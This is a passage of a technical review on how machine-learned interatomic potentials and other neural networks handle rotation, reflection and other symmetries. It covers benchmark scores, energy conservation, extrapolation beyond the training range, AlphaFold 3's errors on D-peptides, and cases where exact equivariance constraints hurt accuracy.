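In October 2026, Hänseroth and Dreßler published a much harsher verdict on learned rotation symmetry. Each of the fourteen tests that they ran on 64 potentials turns a deviation d into a score

S = exp(−d/λ),

where λ sets the test's sensitivity. For rotation they used a cluster of 13 atoms of one element, turned it to eight random orientations, and added the average change in energy, in meV, to the average error in the turned forces, in meV/Å. For this test λ is 1. They repeated it for ten elements and averaged the scores.

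Most models with built-in rotation symmetry scored above 0.98. PET, Orb and AllScAIP all scored 0.000.

The models in between show that a built-in symmetry can also be imperfect in practice. MatterSim uses only invariant quantities, but its two versions still scored 0.90 and 0.82, probably because of rounding error in 32-bit arithmetic. Two versions of EquiformerV2 scored 0.05 and 0.02, nearly as low as the unconstrained models, probably because of its coarse grid. EquiformerV3, which fixed that defect, scored 0.95.

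A model can score zero even when its broken symmetry has no measurable effect on a simulation. The scores have three decimals, so a printed zero requires a deviation above about 5 for every one of the ten elements. The water model of Langer and colleagues had symmetry errors of 8.0 meV and 1.2 meV/Å in the liquid. These add up to 9.2, and exp(−9.2) is 0.0001, so that model would also get a zero, although its simulations of liquid water were indistinguishable from those of the averaged model. The two studies measured the deviations slightly differently, but not enough to change the conclusion.

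It is also compatible with much larger errors, and the other numbers for PET-OAM-XL suggest that its errors on these clusters were larger. Hänseroth and Dreßler combine the fourteen scores by multiplying them and taking the fourteenth root, which gives this model 0.11 overall. The other thirteen scores multiply to 0.027, so the rotation score must have been about 10⁻¹², the lowest value the calculation allows, and the deviation must have exceeded 20 for every element. An energy error of 15 meV together with a force error of 15 meV/Å would be enough to produce that score, but so would errors a hundred times as large.

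A bare cluster of 13 atoms is probably a hard case for PET-OAM, which trained on crystals that repeat in all directions. Langer and colleagues likewise found much larger symmetry errors in a lone molecule than in the liquid their model had trained on. PET-OAM can rank second on the crystal leaderboard and still score zero for rotation because the leaderboard measures accuracy on crystals, while the rotation test measures symmetry on isolated clusters with a threshold near 1 meV. Someone screening crystals can mostly rely on the leaderboard, but the zero is a reason to measure the symmetry error in meV before using PET-OAM to simulate small metal particles.

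The overall score deserves less weight than the separate scores because it is their product and one failure dominates it. Leaving out the rotation test would raise PET-OAM-XL's overall score from 0.11 to 0.76, about the same as EquiformerV3's (0.76) and above eSEN-30M-OAM's (0.70).

Hänseroth and Dreßler say that unconstrained models have a known remedy that requires few resources, which is to add rotated copies of the structures to the training data. But Bigi and colleagues already applied random rotations and inversions in every PET training run, so the zeros in the table already reflect augmentation. Training for longer or on more kinds of structure might shrink the error further, but a score of 0.9 would require a total deviation of about 0.1, at least 200 times less than PET-OAM-XL's. No published result suggests that augmentation alone can achieve this, though averaging over a large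 grid of rotations or using an exact wrapper could.

### Mirror images and repeated cells

Two more tests in the same suite measure symmetries that matter when the shape of the simulation cell can change.

One test concerns reflections. Shear stress in the xy-plane tends to slant a rectangular cell. Reflecting a crystal in x reverses the sign of this stress, so if the crystal is its own mirror image in x, the stress must be zero. Hänseroth and Dreßler built a four-atom crystal in which only reflections forbid xy-shear stress, and compared the model's stress on this crystal with its stress on the inverted copy. A deviation of 0.1% of the total stress gives a score of 0.37.

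MACE and GRACE, which build in reflections, scored 1.000. Several models that build in only rotations did badly:

| Model | Symmetry built in | Mirror score |
|---|---|---|
| MACE-MPA-0 | rotations and reflections | 1.000 |
| PET-OAM-XL | neither | 0.30 |
| EquiformerV3 | rotations | 0.21 |
| UMA (three versions) | rotations | 0.13 to 0.18 |
| DPA-4-Pro | rotations | 0.04 |
| PET-MAD-S | neither | 0.03 |

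PET-OAM-XL, which learned reflections from inverted training copies, did better than several constrained models that don't build in reflections. PET-MAD-S did worse than nearly all of them, so augmentation doesn't guarantee a good result. The false stresses are small, about 0.1% of the total for PET-OAM-XL and 0.3% for DPA-4-Pro. But a simulation at constant pressure lets the cell deform in response, and a false shear stress that keeps the same sign slowly changes the cell's angles. Averaging the stress over the crystal and its inverted copy removes the error exactly but doubles the computation.

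The other test checks whether a prediction depends on how a researcher describes a crystal. A program can represent the same crystal as one cell or as a block of eight identical cells, and the block must have exactly eight times the energy. Hänseroth and Dreßler combined this comparison with a slanted description of the crystal, a shift of all the atoms and a reordering of them. PET-OAM-XL scored 0.996, since it builds in symmetry under shifts and reordering and uses only nearby atoms. AllScAIP connects every atom in the cell to every other, so its prediction can depend on how many copies the cell contains. It scored 0.15 with conservative forces and 0.001 with direct forces. This weakness is unrelated to rotation, and UMA-S-1p2 scored 0.000 even though it builds in rotation symmetry.

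### The worse fault: forces that don't conserve energy

Direct forces have already done worse than conservative ones in crystal relaxation, vibrations and elasticity. In molecular dynamics the gap is wider still.

*The dark side of the forces* compares conservative and direct versions of PET trained on bulk water. The direct version's force error was 24.8 meV/Å, against 19.4 for the conservative one, which looks like a modest loss of accuracy. The paper also measures how far the direct forces are from being the slope of any energy. If forces are such a slope, moving one coordinate changes the force along a second at the same rate as moving the second changes the force along the first. On a scale from 0 to 1, where higher means a larger violation of this condition, the direct PET scored 0.004, Orb v2 0.015 and Equiformer 0.017.

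A violation of 0.4% was enough to ruin a simulation without a thermostat. The direct PET heated the water by about 7 K per picosecond, enough to take it from 300 K to 600 K in a little over 40 picoseconds. This is an energy drift of at least 2.7 meV per molecule per picosecond. Orb v2, which had not trained on this dataset, heated the water about ten times faster. The random rotations of Langer and colleagues caused a drift of a few tens of meV per molecule per nanosecond, roughly a hundred times slower than the direct PET's.

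A thermostat can remove the extra heat, but it can't always remove it from the atoms that received it. Bigi and colleagues tried two kinds. A local thermostat corrects the speed of every atom separately. A strong one held the temperature within 0.1 K of the target for PET, but it also slowed diffusion by a factor of about five, so the simulation needed to run longer and lost the speed advantage of direct forces. A global thermostat rescales all the speeds together and disturbs the motion much less. With direct forces it gave the right average temperature and the wrong temperature for each element:

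| Water at 300 K, global thermostat | Average (K) | Hydrogen (K) | Oxygen (K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PET, conservative forces | +0.1 | −0.4 | +1.0 |
| PET, direct forces | +0.3 | −4.4 | +9.9 |
| Orb v2, direct forces | +1.0 | +36 | −70 |
| PET, direct forces with a conservative correction every 8 steps | 0.0 | −0.1 | +0.1 |

The numbers are deviations from 300 K. In the Orb simulation, the hydrogen atoms were more than 100 K hotter than the oxygen atoms they were bonded to. This is impossible in a real liquid at equilibrium, even though the average temperature looks almost exactly right.

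The last row is the remedy that Bigi and colleagues recommend. They trained one network to produce both direct and conservative forces, ran the simulation with the direct forces, and applied the difference between the two as a correction at every eighth step. This took about 20% longer than using direct forces alone, and the results were essentially indistinguishable from those of a fully conservative simulation.

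Broken rotation symmetry is also much easier to detect than broken energy conservation. A researcher can rotate a structure a few times and compare the answers, whereas a complete check of energy conservation requires computing how every force responds to every coordinate, which takes 3N evaluations for N atoms. Directly predicted forces can also disrupt relaxation by pushing a structure round a closed loop indefinitely, so that the forces never settle to zero. Bigi and colleagues found that accurate direct models usually reached a sensible structure anyway, while a less accurate one failed catastrophically.

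Two of the 64 potentials are versions of Orb v3 that share the same network, so comparing them isolates the effect of deriving forces from the energy (the conservative version) instead of predicting them directly (the direct version). On the test that compares forces with the slope of the energy along a stretched bond, the conservative version scored 0.82 and the direct version 0.21. Both scored 0.000 for rotation. For a simulation of bulk material, the difference on the force test is likely to matter far more than the identical rotation scores.

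A simulation can fail even when the model has exact symmetry and conservative forces. Hänseroth and Dreßler took a small MACE model, which has both, and trained it further on 572 calculations for a layered crystal of molybdenum and sulfur. Of the three versions they made, the one in which all the weights were free to change had the lowest force error, and it passed the tests for rotation, reflection and energy conservation to within rounding error. But when they used it to simulate a crystal of sulfur rings, the temperature rose to nearly 2,000 K within 100 steps, and the simulation broke down at step 140.

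## Does a learned symmetry hold beyond the training range?

The MACE model that failed on sulfur rings had exact symmetry, but it had last trained on a different material. Inputs can fall outside a network's training range in three ways:

- They can be new transformations of familiar content, such as a molecule in an orientation that the training data lack.
- They can be larger systems, such as a box of 10,000 water molecules after training on boxes of 64.
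- They can have new content, such as unfamiliar elements, bonds or crystal structures.

A built-in symmetry guarantees equal accuracy only for new transformations. Accuracy on larger systems depends on locality and additivity. If each atom's energy depends only on its near surroundings, and the total energy is the sum over atoms, then an atom inside a large box of water is in the same situation as one inside a small box. There is no comparable guarantee for new content.

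### What exact symmetry transfers

Wang (2026), in *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*, gives a short proof of the guarantee. Let y be the correct answer for x, so that ρ(g)y is the correct answer for gx. For an equivariant model f,

‖f(gx) − ρ(g)y‖ = ‖ρ(g)(f(x) − y)‖ = ‖f(x) − y‖.

The last step holds because rotating an error doesn't change its length. The model's error is therefore the same along the whole orbit, even if the training data contained only one orientation.

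The equation doesn't make the error small, though. Wang trained networks to predict how a scene changes after an action, using only orientations between 0 and 90 degrees about one axis. In three dimensions, the equivariant model's squared error was about 0.43 at every orientation, on a scale where predicting no change gives an error of 1.

A larger unconstrained network fitted the training orientations at least as well. Without augmentation, its error on unseen orientations was 13 times higher in two dimensions and 17 times higher in three. With augmentation over all rotations, the increase was 6% to 46%. These are laptop-scale experiments by one author, so the factors are weak evidence about large networks, but the proof applies at any scale.

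The worst result came from a test that also shifted the objects. The unconstrained network's error rose by a median factor of 25, and by a factor of 157 in the worst run. Wang attributes this to the network's raw coordinate inputs, which fell far outside the training range. The equivariant model subtracts the object's centre first, so shifts can't affect it.

### Rotations and shifts

Shifts cause this trouble because they have no upper limit. Rotations, by contrast, form a compact group, and turning an object far enough brings it back to where it started. If a researcher draws training rotations evenly from the whole group, no orientation lies outside the training range. The same is true of reflections and of exchanging atoms, since both groups are finite.

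Translation and scaling are unbounded, so any training set leaves out larger shifts and sizes. No probability distribution covers all shifts evenly either. Augmentation can therefore teach a network only a limited range of shifts or sizes. Whether the symmetry holds beyond that range depends on how the network computes its answer.

Even for rotations, training on every orientation doesn't cover every input, as PET's false torque on a lone water molecule showed. Gerken and Kessel proved in 2024 that, in one idealized case, the average prediction of many very wide networks trained on fully augmented data is equivariant even for inputs unlike the training data. The theorem doesn't cover the individual networks.

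### When one class lacks a pose

Augmentation also requires that the researcher can carry out the transformation. It is easy to rotate a molecule in a computer, but a photograph of a chair can't be rotated to show the back, because the photograph doesn't contain it. *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data* (Perin and Deny, 2024) compares this to a child who sees toys from every side but heavy furniture from only a few. The question is whether a network could learn from the toys what rotation does, and then recognize the furniture from an unfamiliar side.

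The test used handwritten digits, each rotated to eight angles 45 degrees apart. The training data contained nine of the digits at every angle and the remaining one, say the 5, at every angle except upright. A fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision Transformer all did well on ordinary test images and much worse on upright 5s. Training for more than 1,000 epochs didn't help. Accuracy on the missing angle rose when the angles were closer together, and with enough angles the networks succeeded.

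Their explanation uses a standard approximation. A very wide network trained by gradient descent behaves like kernel regression, with the architecture fixing how similar any two inputs count as being. Suppose two classes, labelled +1 and −1, each consist of N rotated copies of one example, and the copies of the two classes alternate evenly around a ring. If one copy is missing from the training data, the error in its predicted label is

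ε = λ_N⁻¹ / ⟨λ⁻¹⟩.

The λs are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities, and each belongs to one wave-like pattern of labels around the ring. λ_N belongs to the pattern that alternates between +1 and −1 at every step, as the correct labels do. The angled brackets denote an average over all patterns. The prediction is (1 − ε) times the correct label, so it is exact when ε = 0 and puts the copy in the wrong class when ε is above 1.

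To see how this behaves, place each class on its own ring of radius 1, with the two rings facing each other a distance Δ apart, and let the similarity of two points at distance d be exp(−d²). The formula gives these errors:

| Distance Δ between the rings | ε with 4 orientations per class | ε with 8 orientations per class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.4 | 10 |
| 1 | 1.06 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.15 |

At Δ = 1 with four orientations, the missing point's nearest neighbours belong to the wrong class (1.26 away, against 1.41 for its own class). With eight orientations, they belong to its own class (0.77 away, against 1.07 for the wrong class). If the rings coincide, the nearest neighbours belong to the wrong class, and adding orientations brings them closer.

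Kernel regression thus succeeds when the classes are far apart and their orbits are densely sampled, because the missing pose then resembles other poses of the same object. The other class's complete orbit doesn't help, because kernel regression can't apply the rotations in it to a different object. Perin and Deny conclude that conventional networks have no mechanism for learning a symmetry that isn't already built into their architecture.

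That conclusion is strongest for infinitely wide networks, whose similarity function stays fixed during training. Real networks adapt their features to the task, but the formula still matched the errors of ordinary trained networks reasonably well on pairs of digits.

### Training on small transformations and testing on large ones

The Transformers of Santos-Escriche and colleagues extended their symmetries much more successfully. The team trained them on small transformations of the same everyday objects as before and tested them on larger ones. Every object fits between −1 and 1 on each axis, so a shift of 2 moves it by at least its full width.

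| Symmetry | Range in training | Range in the harder test | Result in the harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation, with or without reflection | 0 to 90 degrees | 90 to 180 degrees | Transformer slightly less accurate than PointNet, far ahead of DeepSets |
| Translation | 0 to 1.5 | 1.5 to 3 | hardest for all three; Transformer slightly ahead of PointNet, DeepSets close to guessing |
| Scaling | 1 to 1.5 times | 1.5 to 2 times | easy for all three |

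The comparison networks had about as many weights as the Transformer. DeepSets processes each point separately and adds up the results. PointNet does something similar, but it also contains small networks that learn to straighten the input. The Transformer has no part designed for this, but it nearly matched PointNet on rotations. Its predictions changed much less than PointNet's when an object was translated.

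A test on QM9, a dataset of small organic molecules, gave a similar result. The Transformer kept most of its accuracy on the larger transformations, and training on more copies transformed within the small range improved its predictions on the large range. Translation was again the exception, although it was among the easiest symmetries to learn within a fixed range.

Two differences from the digit experiments probably explain the better results. Santos-Escriche and colleagues transformed every object, so no class lacked a pose that the others had, and they gave their networks coordinates instead of pixels. Dot products of coordinates, which attention can approximate, stay the same under any rotation, including one that never occurred in training. Rotating an image moves brightness among hundreds of pixels, and the first layer has no similarly simple quantity to use.

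The harder test only reached twice the largest shift and rotation in training, which isn't far for an unbounded group. The Transformer's way of handling shifts will also fail once the shift is large enough. LayerNorm limits the length of the landmark vector that the network subtracts, but the position in the residual stream grows with the shift without limit.

### Held-out angles in images

In *Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition*, Dinh and Deny (2026) tried to make a learned image symmetry extend beyond the training range. They placed digits on noisy checkerboards and trained on rotations of up to 72 degrees either way, or on shifts of up to four pixels in images 28 pixels wide. An encoder turns each image into 70 numbers, and a learned matrix φ represents one step of the transformation, such as a 36-degree turn. Applying φ five times should represent a half-turn,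 although the network never trained on one.

At test time the rotation is unknown, so the program tries every power of φ, keeps the result closest to a stored set of reference examples, and classifies that. The table shows accuracy on the nine digits used; random guessing would get 11%.

| Transformation | Plain network, training range | Plain network, outside it | With learned φ, outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
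| Rotation | 74–79% | 25–32% | 86–87% |
| Vertical shift | 78–83% | 14–51% | 91–93% |
| Horizontal shift | 88–89% | 28–80% | 72–93% |

The plain network is very small, with a single linear layer as its encoder, so its collapse is weak evidence about modern vision models. The images also wrap around at the edges, so shifts that would normally be unbounded repeat after 14 steps. Training pushed φ towards returning to its starting point after 70 steps. Dinh and Deny present this as a loose assumption that they didn't match to the true period, but 70 is a multiple of both 10, the period of the rotations, and 14, the period of the shifts, so it fits both exactly. They also acknowledge that nobody has shown that such methods work outside the training range on large, complex datasets.

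Li and Cheng (2026), in *Generator-Aligned Representation Interfaces for Diagnostic Soft Equivariance*, withheld rotations about the z-axis from a network that processes several rotated views of a 3D object in parallel. When they replaced half-turns about the x- and y-axes with quarter-turns, accuracy on objects rotated about the z-axis rose by 9 percentage points. Adding views rotated about z raised it by only another 0.5 points. A possible explanation from group theory is that a quarter-turn about x, one about y and then one back about x combine into a quarter-turn about z, whereas no combination of half-turns about x and y produces a quarter-turn. Li and Cheng caution that good results on a finite set of test rotations don't certify equivariance over the whole group.

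### Mirror-image peptides

Training data can cover even a two-element group badly if one of the two forms is rare, as happens with mirror images of proteins. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed (L) amino acids rather than the mirror-image (D) forms. Because mirror images have the same energy, a protein made only of D amino acids folds into the mirror image of its L counterpart. Drug designers are interested in D-peptides, which are short chains of D amino acids, because the enzymes that digest proteins break them down less easily. Few experimental structures of D-peptides exist, so there are few training examples.

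AlphaFold 3 predicts the structures of proteins and the molecules bound to them, and learns rotation symmetry from augmentation. *Has AlphaFold 3 Solved the Protein Folding Problem for D-Peptides?* reports 3,255 experiments on D-peptides bound to ordinary proteins. Although the input specified the handedness of every residue, the model got it wrong 51% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Its developers had reported a 4.4% error rate on PoseBusters, a benchmark of varied handed molecules. Running the model with more random seeds didn't lower the error rate on D-peptides. It also placed many peptides the wrong way round in the binding pocket, and its confidence scores didn't separate good predictions from bad ones.

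*HighRes_Builder*, a tool for modelling unusual amino acids, found that AlphaFold 3 gave about 64% of them the correct handedness, regardless of which of several methods generated the input shapes. It also reports that AlphaFold 3 consistently turns D residues into L residues. If that were always true, a peptide made entirely of D residues would have an error rate near 100%, not 51%. The two test sets differ, and the 64% may combine L-type residues that the model got right with D residues that it got wrong. Either way, the model doesn't reliably reproduce the handedness in its input.

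Exact mirror symmetry would solve only part of this problem:

| Complex | Its mirror image | Is either common in training data? |
|---|---|---|
| L-peptide on L-protein | D-peptide on D-protein | yes, the first |
| D-peptide on L-protein | L-peptide on D-protein | no |

A model with built-in mirror symmetry would predict a D-peptide bound to a D-protein as accurately as the ordinary complex of an L-peptide and an L-protein. But D-peptide drugs have to bind to natural L-proteins, and the mirror image of that complex, an L-peptide on a D-protein, is just as unfamiliar. Mirror symmetry therefore can't supply everything the model needs to predict how these drugs bind.

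Protein designers use the exact symmetry differently, by designing against the mirror image of a target. *Accurate de novo design of heterochiral protein–protein interactions* reversed the sign of every x coordinate in the target to get its mirror image, then designed ordinary L-proteins to bind to it. The mirror image of a successful design is a D-protein that binds to the natural target. *Mirror-Score* (2026) checks the reflection by testing whether every angle along the protein's backbone changes sign. Laboratories can do the same with real molecules by synthesizing a D-version of the target and screening L-peptides against it. *Mirror-Peptidizer* does that screening on a computer, so nobody has to make the D-version of the target.

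Learned design models still lose accuracy on D-peptides, the mirror images of L-peptides. *Cross-Chirality Generalization by Axial Vectors for Hetero-Chiral Protein-Peptide Interaction Design* (2026) compared several models on both. The average binding score of RFDiffusion, a widely used protein design model, weakened from −3.30 for L-peptides to −1.77 for D-peptides (more negative is better). Models that describe each residue by a standard set of axes produced L-peptides even when the task called for D-peptides, and models with no explicit rule about handedness mixed L- and D-residues within one peptide.

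### Larger systems and stretched molecules

Langer and colleagues could simulate 512 water molecules with a model trained on smaller boxes because of locality and additivity. These assumptions fail when distant atoms affect each other strongly. Two unit charges r ångströms apart in empty space have an interaction energy of 14.4/r eV, which is 1.44 eV at 10 Å and 0.72 eV at 20 Å. A model that passes information no further than 10 Å gives both arrangements the same energy, missing a difference of 0.72 eV, about 28 times the thermal energy at room temperature.

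AllScAIP avoids the limit because it connects every atom to every other. One of its tests compresses or stretches groups of molecules by a common factor and compares the predicted energies with the reference calculations. Qu and colleagues report these errors:

| Model | Rotation built in? | Forces | Energy error (meV) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AllScAIP, medium | no | direct | 10 |
| UMA-S-1p2 | yes | conservative | 32 |
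| AllScAIP, medium | no | conservative | 36 |
| GemNet-OC, 12 Å cutoff | yes | direct | 77 |
| eSEN, medium | yes | direct | 110 |
| UMA-M-1p1 | yes | conservative | 138 |

Qu and colleagues describe their best result as about 90% below that of the second-best model. That figure is correct for eSEN, but the gap is 69% for UMA-S-1p2, which beats the conservative version of AllScAIP.

The less constrained model extrapolated better because it passes information between more distant atoms, and leaving out rotation symmetry contributed little. When Qu and colleagues removed this long-range exchange from a network without angle or distance encodings, its total energy error on biomolecules rose from 22 to 64 meV. The UMA family also improved while keeping built-in rotation symmetry, with error on the stretching test falling from 195 meV for UMA-S-1p1 to 32 meV for its successor.

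Attention over the whole system weakens additivity. Qu and colleagues tested this by placing a second copy of a molecule 1,000 Å from the first, which should exactly double the energy. AllScAIP was off by only 0.005 meV. But identical copies are an easy test for this design. If the attention weights don't depend on distance, duplicating every atom leaves each weighted average unchanged. Two different molecules placed far apart would be a harder test. AllScAIP also did badly on Hänseroth and Dreßler's repeated cells.

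### New chemistry

The catalysis dataset OC20 has a validation set for familiar chemistry and another in which both the catalyst and the molecule on its surface are new. Qu and colleagues compared AllScAIP with UMA on both:

| Model | Rotation built in? | Energy error, familiar (meV) | Energy error, new (meV) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMA-S | yes | 63.6 | 107.0 | 1.68 |
| UMA-M | yes | 43.1 | 70.0 | 1.62 |
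| UMA-L | yes | 32.6 | 49.8 | 1.53 |
| AllScAIP, small | no | 61.1 | 92.8 | 1.52 |
| AllScAIP, medium | no | 59.3 | 92.2 | 1.55 |

Every model's error was 52% to 68% higher on new chemistry, and the constrained models had no advantage in this relative increase. The largest UMA model's error on new chemistry was less than half that of the smallest. AllScAIP barely improved with size here, but Qu and colleagues spent little effort tuning it for this dataset, and UMA was trained on more data with more compute.

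## When does an exact constraint do harm?

Built-in rotation symmetry neither helped nor hurt the models tested on new chemistry. In other cases, an exact constraint makes predictions worse, and faster equivariant layers wouldn't fix that.

### Inputs that are too symmetric

Suppose a transformation g leaves an input x unchanged, so that gx = x. For an equivariant model f,

ρ(g)f(x) = f(gx) = f(x),

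so g leaves the output unchanged as well. The output can have more symmetry than the input but never less. Smidt, Geiger and Miller (2020), in *Finding symmetry-breaking Order Parameters with Euclidean Neural Networks*, identify this with a principle of the physicist Pierre Curie, that any asymmetry in an effect must already exist in its causes.

The rule is physically correct for energies and forces. It prevents a constrained potential from relaxing titanium away from its symmetric energy maximum, but the true forces are also zero there. The rule does harm when the correct answer is one of several equally good ones and nothing in the input singles one out.

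Smidt and colleagues trained equivariant networks to move four points in a plane. One network learned to turn a rectangle into a square quickly and accurately. Another could not learn to turn a square into a rectangle, however long it was trained. If the square's corners are at (±1, ±1) and the rectangle's are at (±1.5, ±0.5), the corner at (1, 1) has to move by (0.5, −0.5). But a half-turn in space about the diagonal through that corner maps the square onto itself and leaves the corner where it is, so an equivariant network can only move the corner along the diagonal. The required move is at right angles to the diagonal, so the network minimizes a squared-error loss by leaving the corner in place.

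A tall rectangle would be as good an answer as a wide one, and the average of the two is the original square. Smidt and colleagues had their network output a pattern of directions for each corner instead of one position. The trained pattern had two equal peaks, one for each rectangle.

The remedy is an extra input z that distinguishes the x-direction from the y-direction. The model can stay exactly equivariant in both inputs together, f(gx, gz) = ρ(g)f(x, z), because the square and z together have less symmetry than the square alone. Smidt and colleagues found a suitable z by training. They started z at zero and alternately updated the weights and z using the gradient of the loss. The loss compares the output with the rectangle, so its gradient can have less symmetry than the square. The simplest pattern they found, x² − y², is positive along one axis and negative along the other.

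A fixed z works if every example breaks the symmetry in the same way. If half the squares become wide rectangles and half become tall ones, z has to vary. *Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation* (Michaeli, Maron and Soudry, 2026) mentions earlier work that uses random extra inputs for this purpose. Suppose z is an arrow pointing in a random direction in the plane. The network can learn to stretch the square along whichever of its two axes lies closer to the arrow. Every run then gives a valid rectangle, and over many runs the wide and tall ones are equally common. If the square rotates, the distribution of outputs rotates with it.

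### Tasks that lack the symmetry

A 6 turned upside down is a 9. A rotation-invariant classifier gives an image and its half-turned copy the same label. If a test set pairs each 6 with its half-turned copy, labeled 9, the classifier gets at most one of each pair right, so its accuracy can't exceed 50%, the level of random guessing.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, turn this into a general bound. An invariant classifier gives every input in an orbit the same label, so its best choice is the orbit's most common label. Its lowest possible error rate is therefore the total probability of data whose label differs from the most common one in their orbit. If 70% of the images are 6s and 30% are 9s, the bound is 30%. If all ten digits are equally common, 6s and 9s make up 20% of the data and the bound is 10%.

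One test of the bound used printed digits and a network that is invariant under quarter-turns and reflections. The network's overall accuracy was 92.5%, against 96.6% for an ordinary convolutional network. It got 63% on 6s and 76% on 9s, where the ordinary network got about 95%. Its overall accuracy was slightly above the theoretical ceiling of 90%, probably because a turned 9 differs a little from a 6 in some fonts. On handwritten digits, the biggest loss was on 2s, where accuracy fell from 98.6% to 91.8% because a flipped 2 looks like a 5.

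For a numerical target, the best invariant prediction is the average of the correct answers over the orbit, and its mean squared error is their variance. The same holds for an equivariant target, such as a force, after rotating the correct answers back to the original frame. This lower bound on the error is the A² of the earlier sections, calculated for the correct answers instead of the model's.

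In the two-atom model, the energy E₀ + ε cos²θ was a flaw because the atoms were alone in space. If the pair sits in a vertical electric field, this form can be correct. An invariant model that receives only the positions of the atoms then has a root-mean-square error of at least 3 meV when ε is 10 meV. Wang, Walters and Yu (2022), in *Approximately Equivariant Networks for Imperfectly Symmetric Dynamics*, prove a bound on the worst-case error. If the correct answers for two inputs on the same orbit differ by D after being rotated back to a common orientation, an equivariant model must be wrong by at least D/2 on one of them. Here D is 10 meV, so the model's error is at least 5 meV for some bond direction.

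The cleanest remedy is to include whatever breaks the symmetry in the input, as Brehmer and colleagues did with gravity in their falling-objects task. If what breaks the symmetry is unknown, a designer can build in a smaller symmetry group, such as rotations about the vertical axis only, or enforce the symmetry only approximately.

A symmetry can also do harm when no label contradicts it. Wang, Zhu and colleagues call a symmetry extrinsic if it turns real inputs into inputs that never occur. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (2022) argued that such a symmetry may still help learning. But in a later test, a simulated robot had to push a red cube to the left and a yellow triangle to the right. The two halves of the table were different shades of grey, so the mirror image of a scene never appeared in the data. An ordinary network could tell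 left from right directly and succeeded 99.5% of the time, while a mirror-equivariant one had to work it out from the shades and succeeded 71.5%.

### Data with a preferred orientation

The robot's training scenes always had the same side on the left. Many standard datasets have a similar bias. ModelNet40, a collection of 3D shapes in 40 categories, usually comes with every object in a standard pose. Rotating an object doesn't change its label, but the standard pose gives clues about the category that a rotation-invariant network can't use.

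*To Augment or Not to Augment?* (Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test for this bias. The dataset is split in two, every example in one half is rotated at random, and a small network is trained to tell the halves apart. Its accuracy on held-out examples stays near 50% if the data have no preferred orientation and approaches 100% if every example has the same recognizable pose. For a finite group with r elements and m equally common poses, the best possible accuracy is 1 − m/(2r). For upright handwritten digits under quarter-turns, that is 1 − 1/8 = 87.5%, and the network reached 86.9%.

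Every benchmark in the table below is strongly biased. In the two molecular datasets, QM9 and QM7b, the bias probably comes from the software and processing steps used to prepare the structures. The last three columns show results on test examples in their original orientation.

| Dataset and target | Accuracy of the orientation test | Ordinary network, no augmentation | Same network trained on rotated copies | Built-in or exactly averaged symmetry |
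|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, accuracy | 86.9% | 98.8% | 97.6% | 98.0% |
| ModelNet40, accuracy | 93.9% | 78.1% | 62.0% | 60.1% |
| QM9, error in size of dipole (debye) | 98.3% | 0.275 | 0.245 | 0.131 |
| QM7b, error in dipole vector (atomic units) | 89.7% | 0.100 | 0.052 | 0.041 |

Building in symmetry lowered the shape classifier's accuracy by 16 to 18 percentage points but halved the dipole errors. The molecules are as biased as the shapes, so the amount of bias doesn't predict the harm. Lawrence and colleagues measured how well the pose predicts the label. An untrained equivariant network assigned every object a pose, and a second network predicted the label from the pose alone. On ModelNet40 the second network was right 12.5% of the time, compared with 8.9% after random rotation. On three QM9 properties, random rotation increased the error by only 2% to 5%, so the pose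 contained almost no useful information. When they aligned the QM7b molecules by their dipoles, random rotation made the error 3.5 times as large, and the ordinary network beat the equivariant one.

This explains why symmetry does no harm on molecules but not why it helps so much. It may help because small parts of a molecule, such as a group of bonded atoms, occur in many orientations even if whole molecules don't. When Lawrence and colleagues ran the orientation test on small neighbourhoods cut from QM9 molecules, its accuracy was 65.9%, compared with 98.3% on whole molecules.

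They also worked out in a simple model how biased data can make symmetry harmful. The model is linear regression with n examples and label noise of variance σ². The correct answer is invariant but the inputs are not evenly spread over their orbits. Take two input features, a and b, where the symmetry reverses the sign of b and the correct answer is simply a. Suppose that b nearly always equals a in the data, with a correlation of 0.99. A plain fit might return 0.6a + 0.4b, which works well on such data. Averaging it over the symmetry afterwards deletes the b term and leaves 0.6a, which is 40% too small. Their formulas give these expected errors:

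- plain fit: 2σ²/(n − 3)
- plain fit, averaged afterwards: about 50σ²/(n − 3)
- fit with augmented training data: σ²/(n − 2)

Averaging after training makes the error 25 times larger, while augmentation halves it. Elesedy and Zaidi proved that averaging would have helped if the data had been symmetric. Lawrence and colleagues show that augmentation always helps in this model when there are more examples than weights, even if the data are biased.

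Augmentation can hurt when a model has more weights than training examples, as most large networks do. It usually helps by removing irrelevant features, which makes the right weights easier to find. This helps little when the irrelevant features closely track the relevant ones, because a model trained without augmentation predicts well from either. But the model also fits the noise in the labels, which does less damage when it is spread over many spare weights. Augmentation removes some of these weights, so the predictions vary more from one training set to another.

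An exact constraint throws away useful information if the inputs the model receives in use all come in the same pose as the training data. Otherwise, the unconstrained model's lead won't hold up in practice. The ordinary network that scored 78.1% on upright shapes got 16.9% on randomly rotated ones.

### Constraints that make training harder

Even when the task and the data are perfectly symmetric, a constrained network may train badly. Xie and Smidt (2025), in *A Tale of Two Symmetries*, show how this can happen in a small network whose three inputs are interchangeable. Exchange symmetry allows only two different weights between the inputs and three hidden neurons. Each neuron has weight θ₁ on its own input and θ₂ on the other two, so the rows of weights are

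(θ₁, θ₂, θ₂), (θ₂, θ₁, θ₂) and (θ₂, θ₂, θ₁).

If θ₁ = θ₂, the neurons are identical, so they receive identical updates and stay identical. The line θ₁ = θ₂ therefore divides the possible networks into two halves, and gradient descent can't cross it. Rescaling the two weights bends this boundary but can't remove it.

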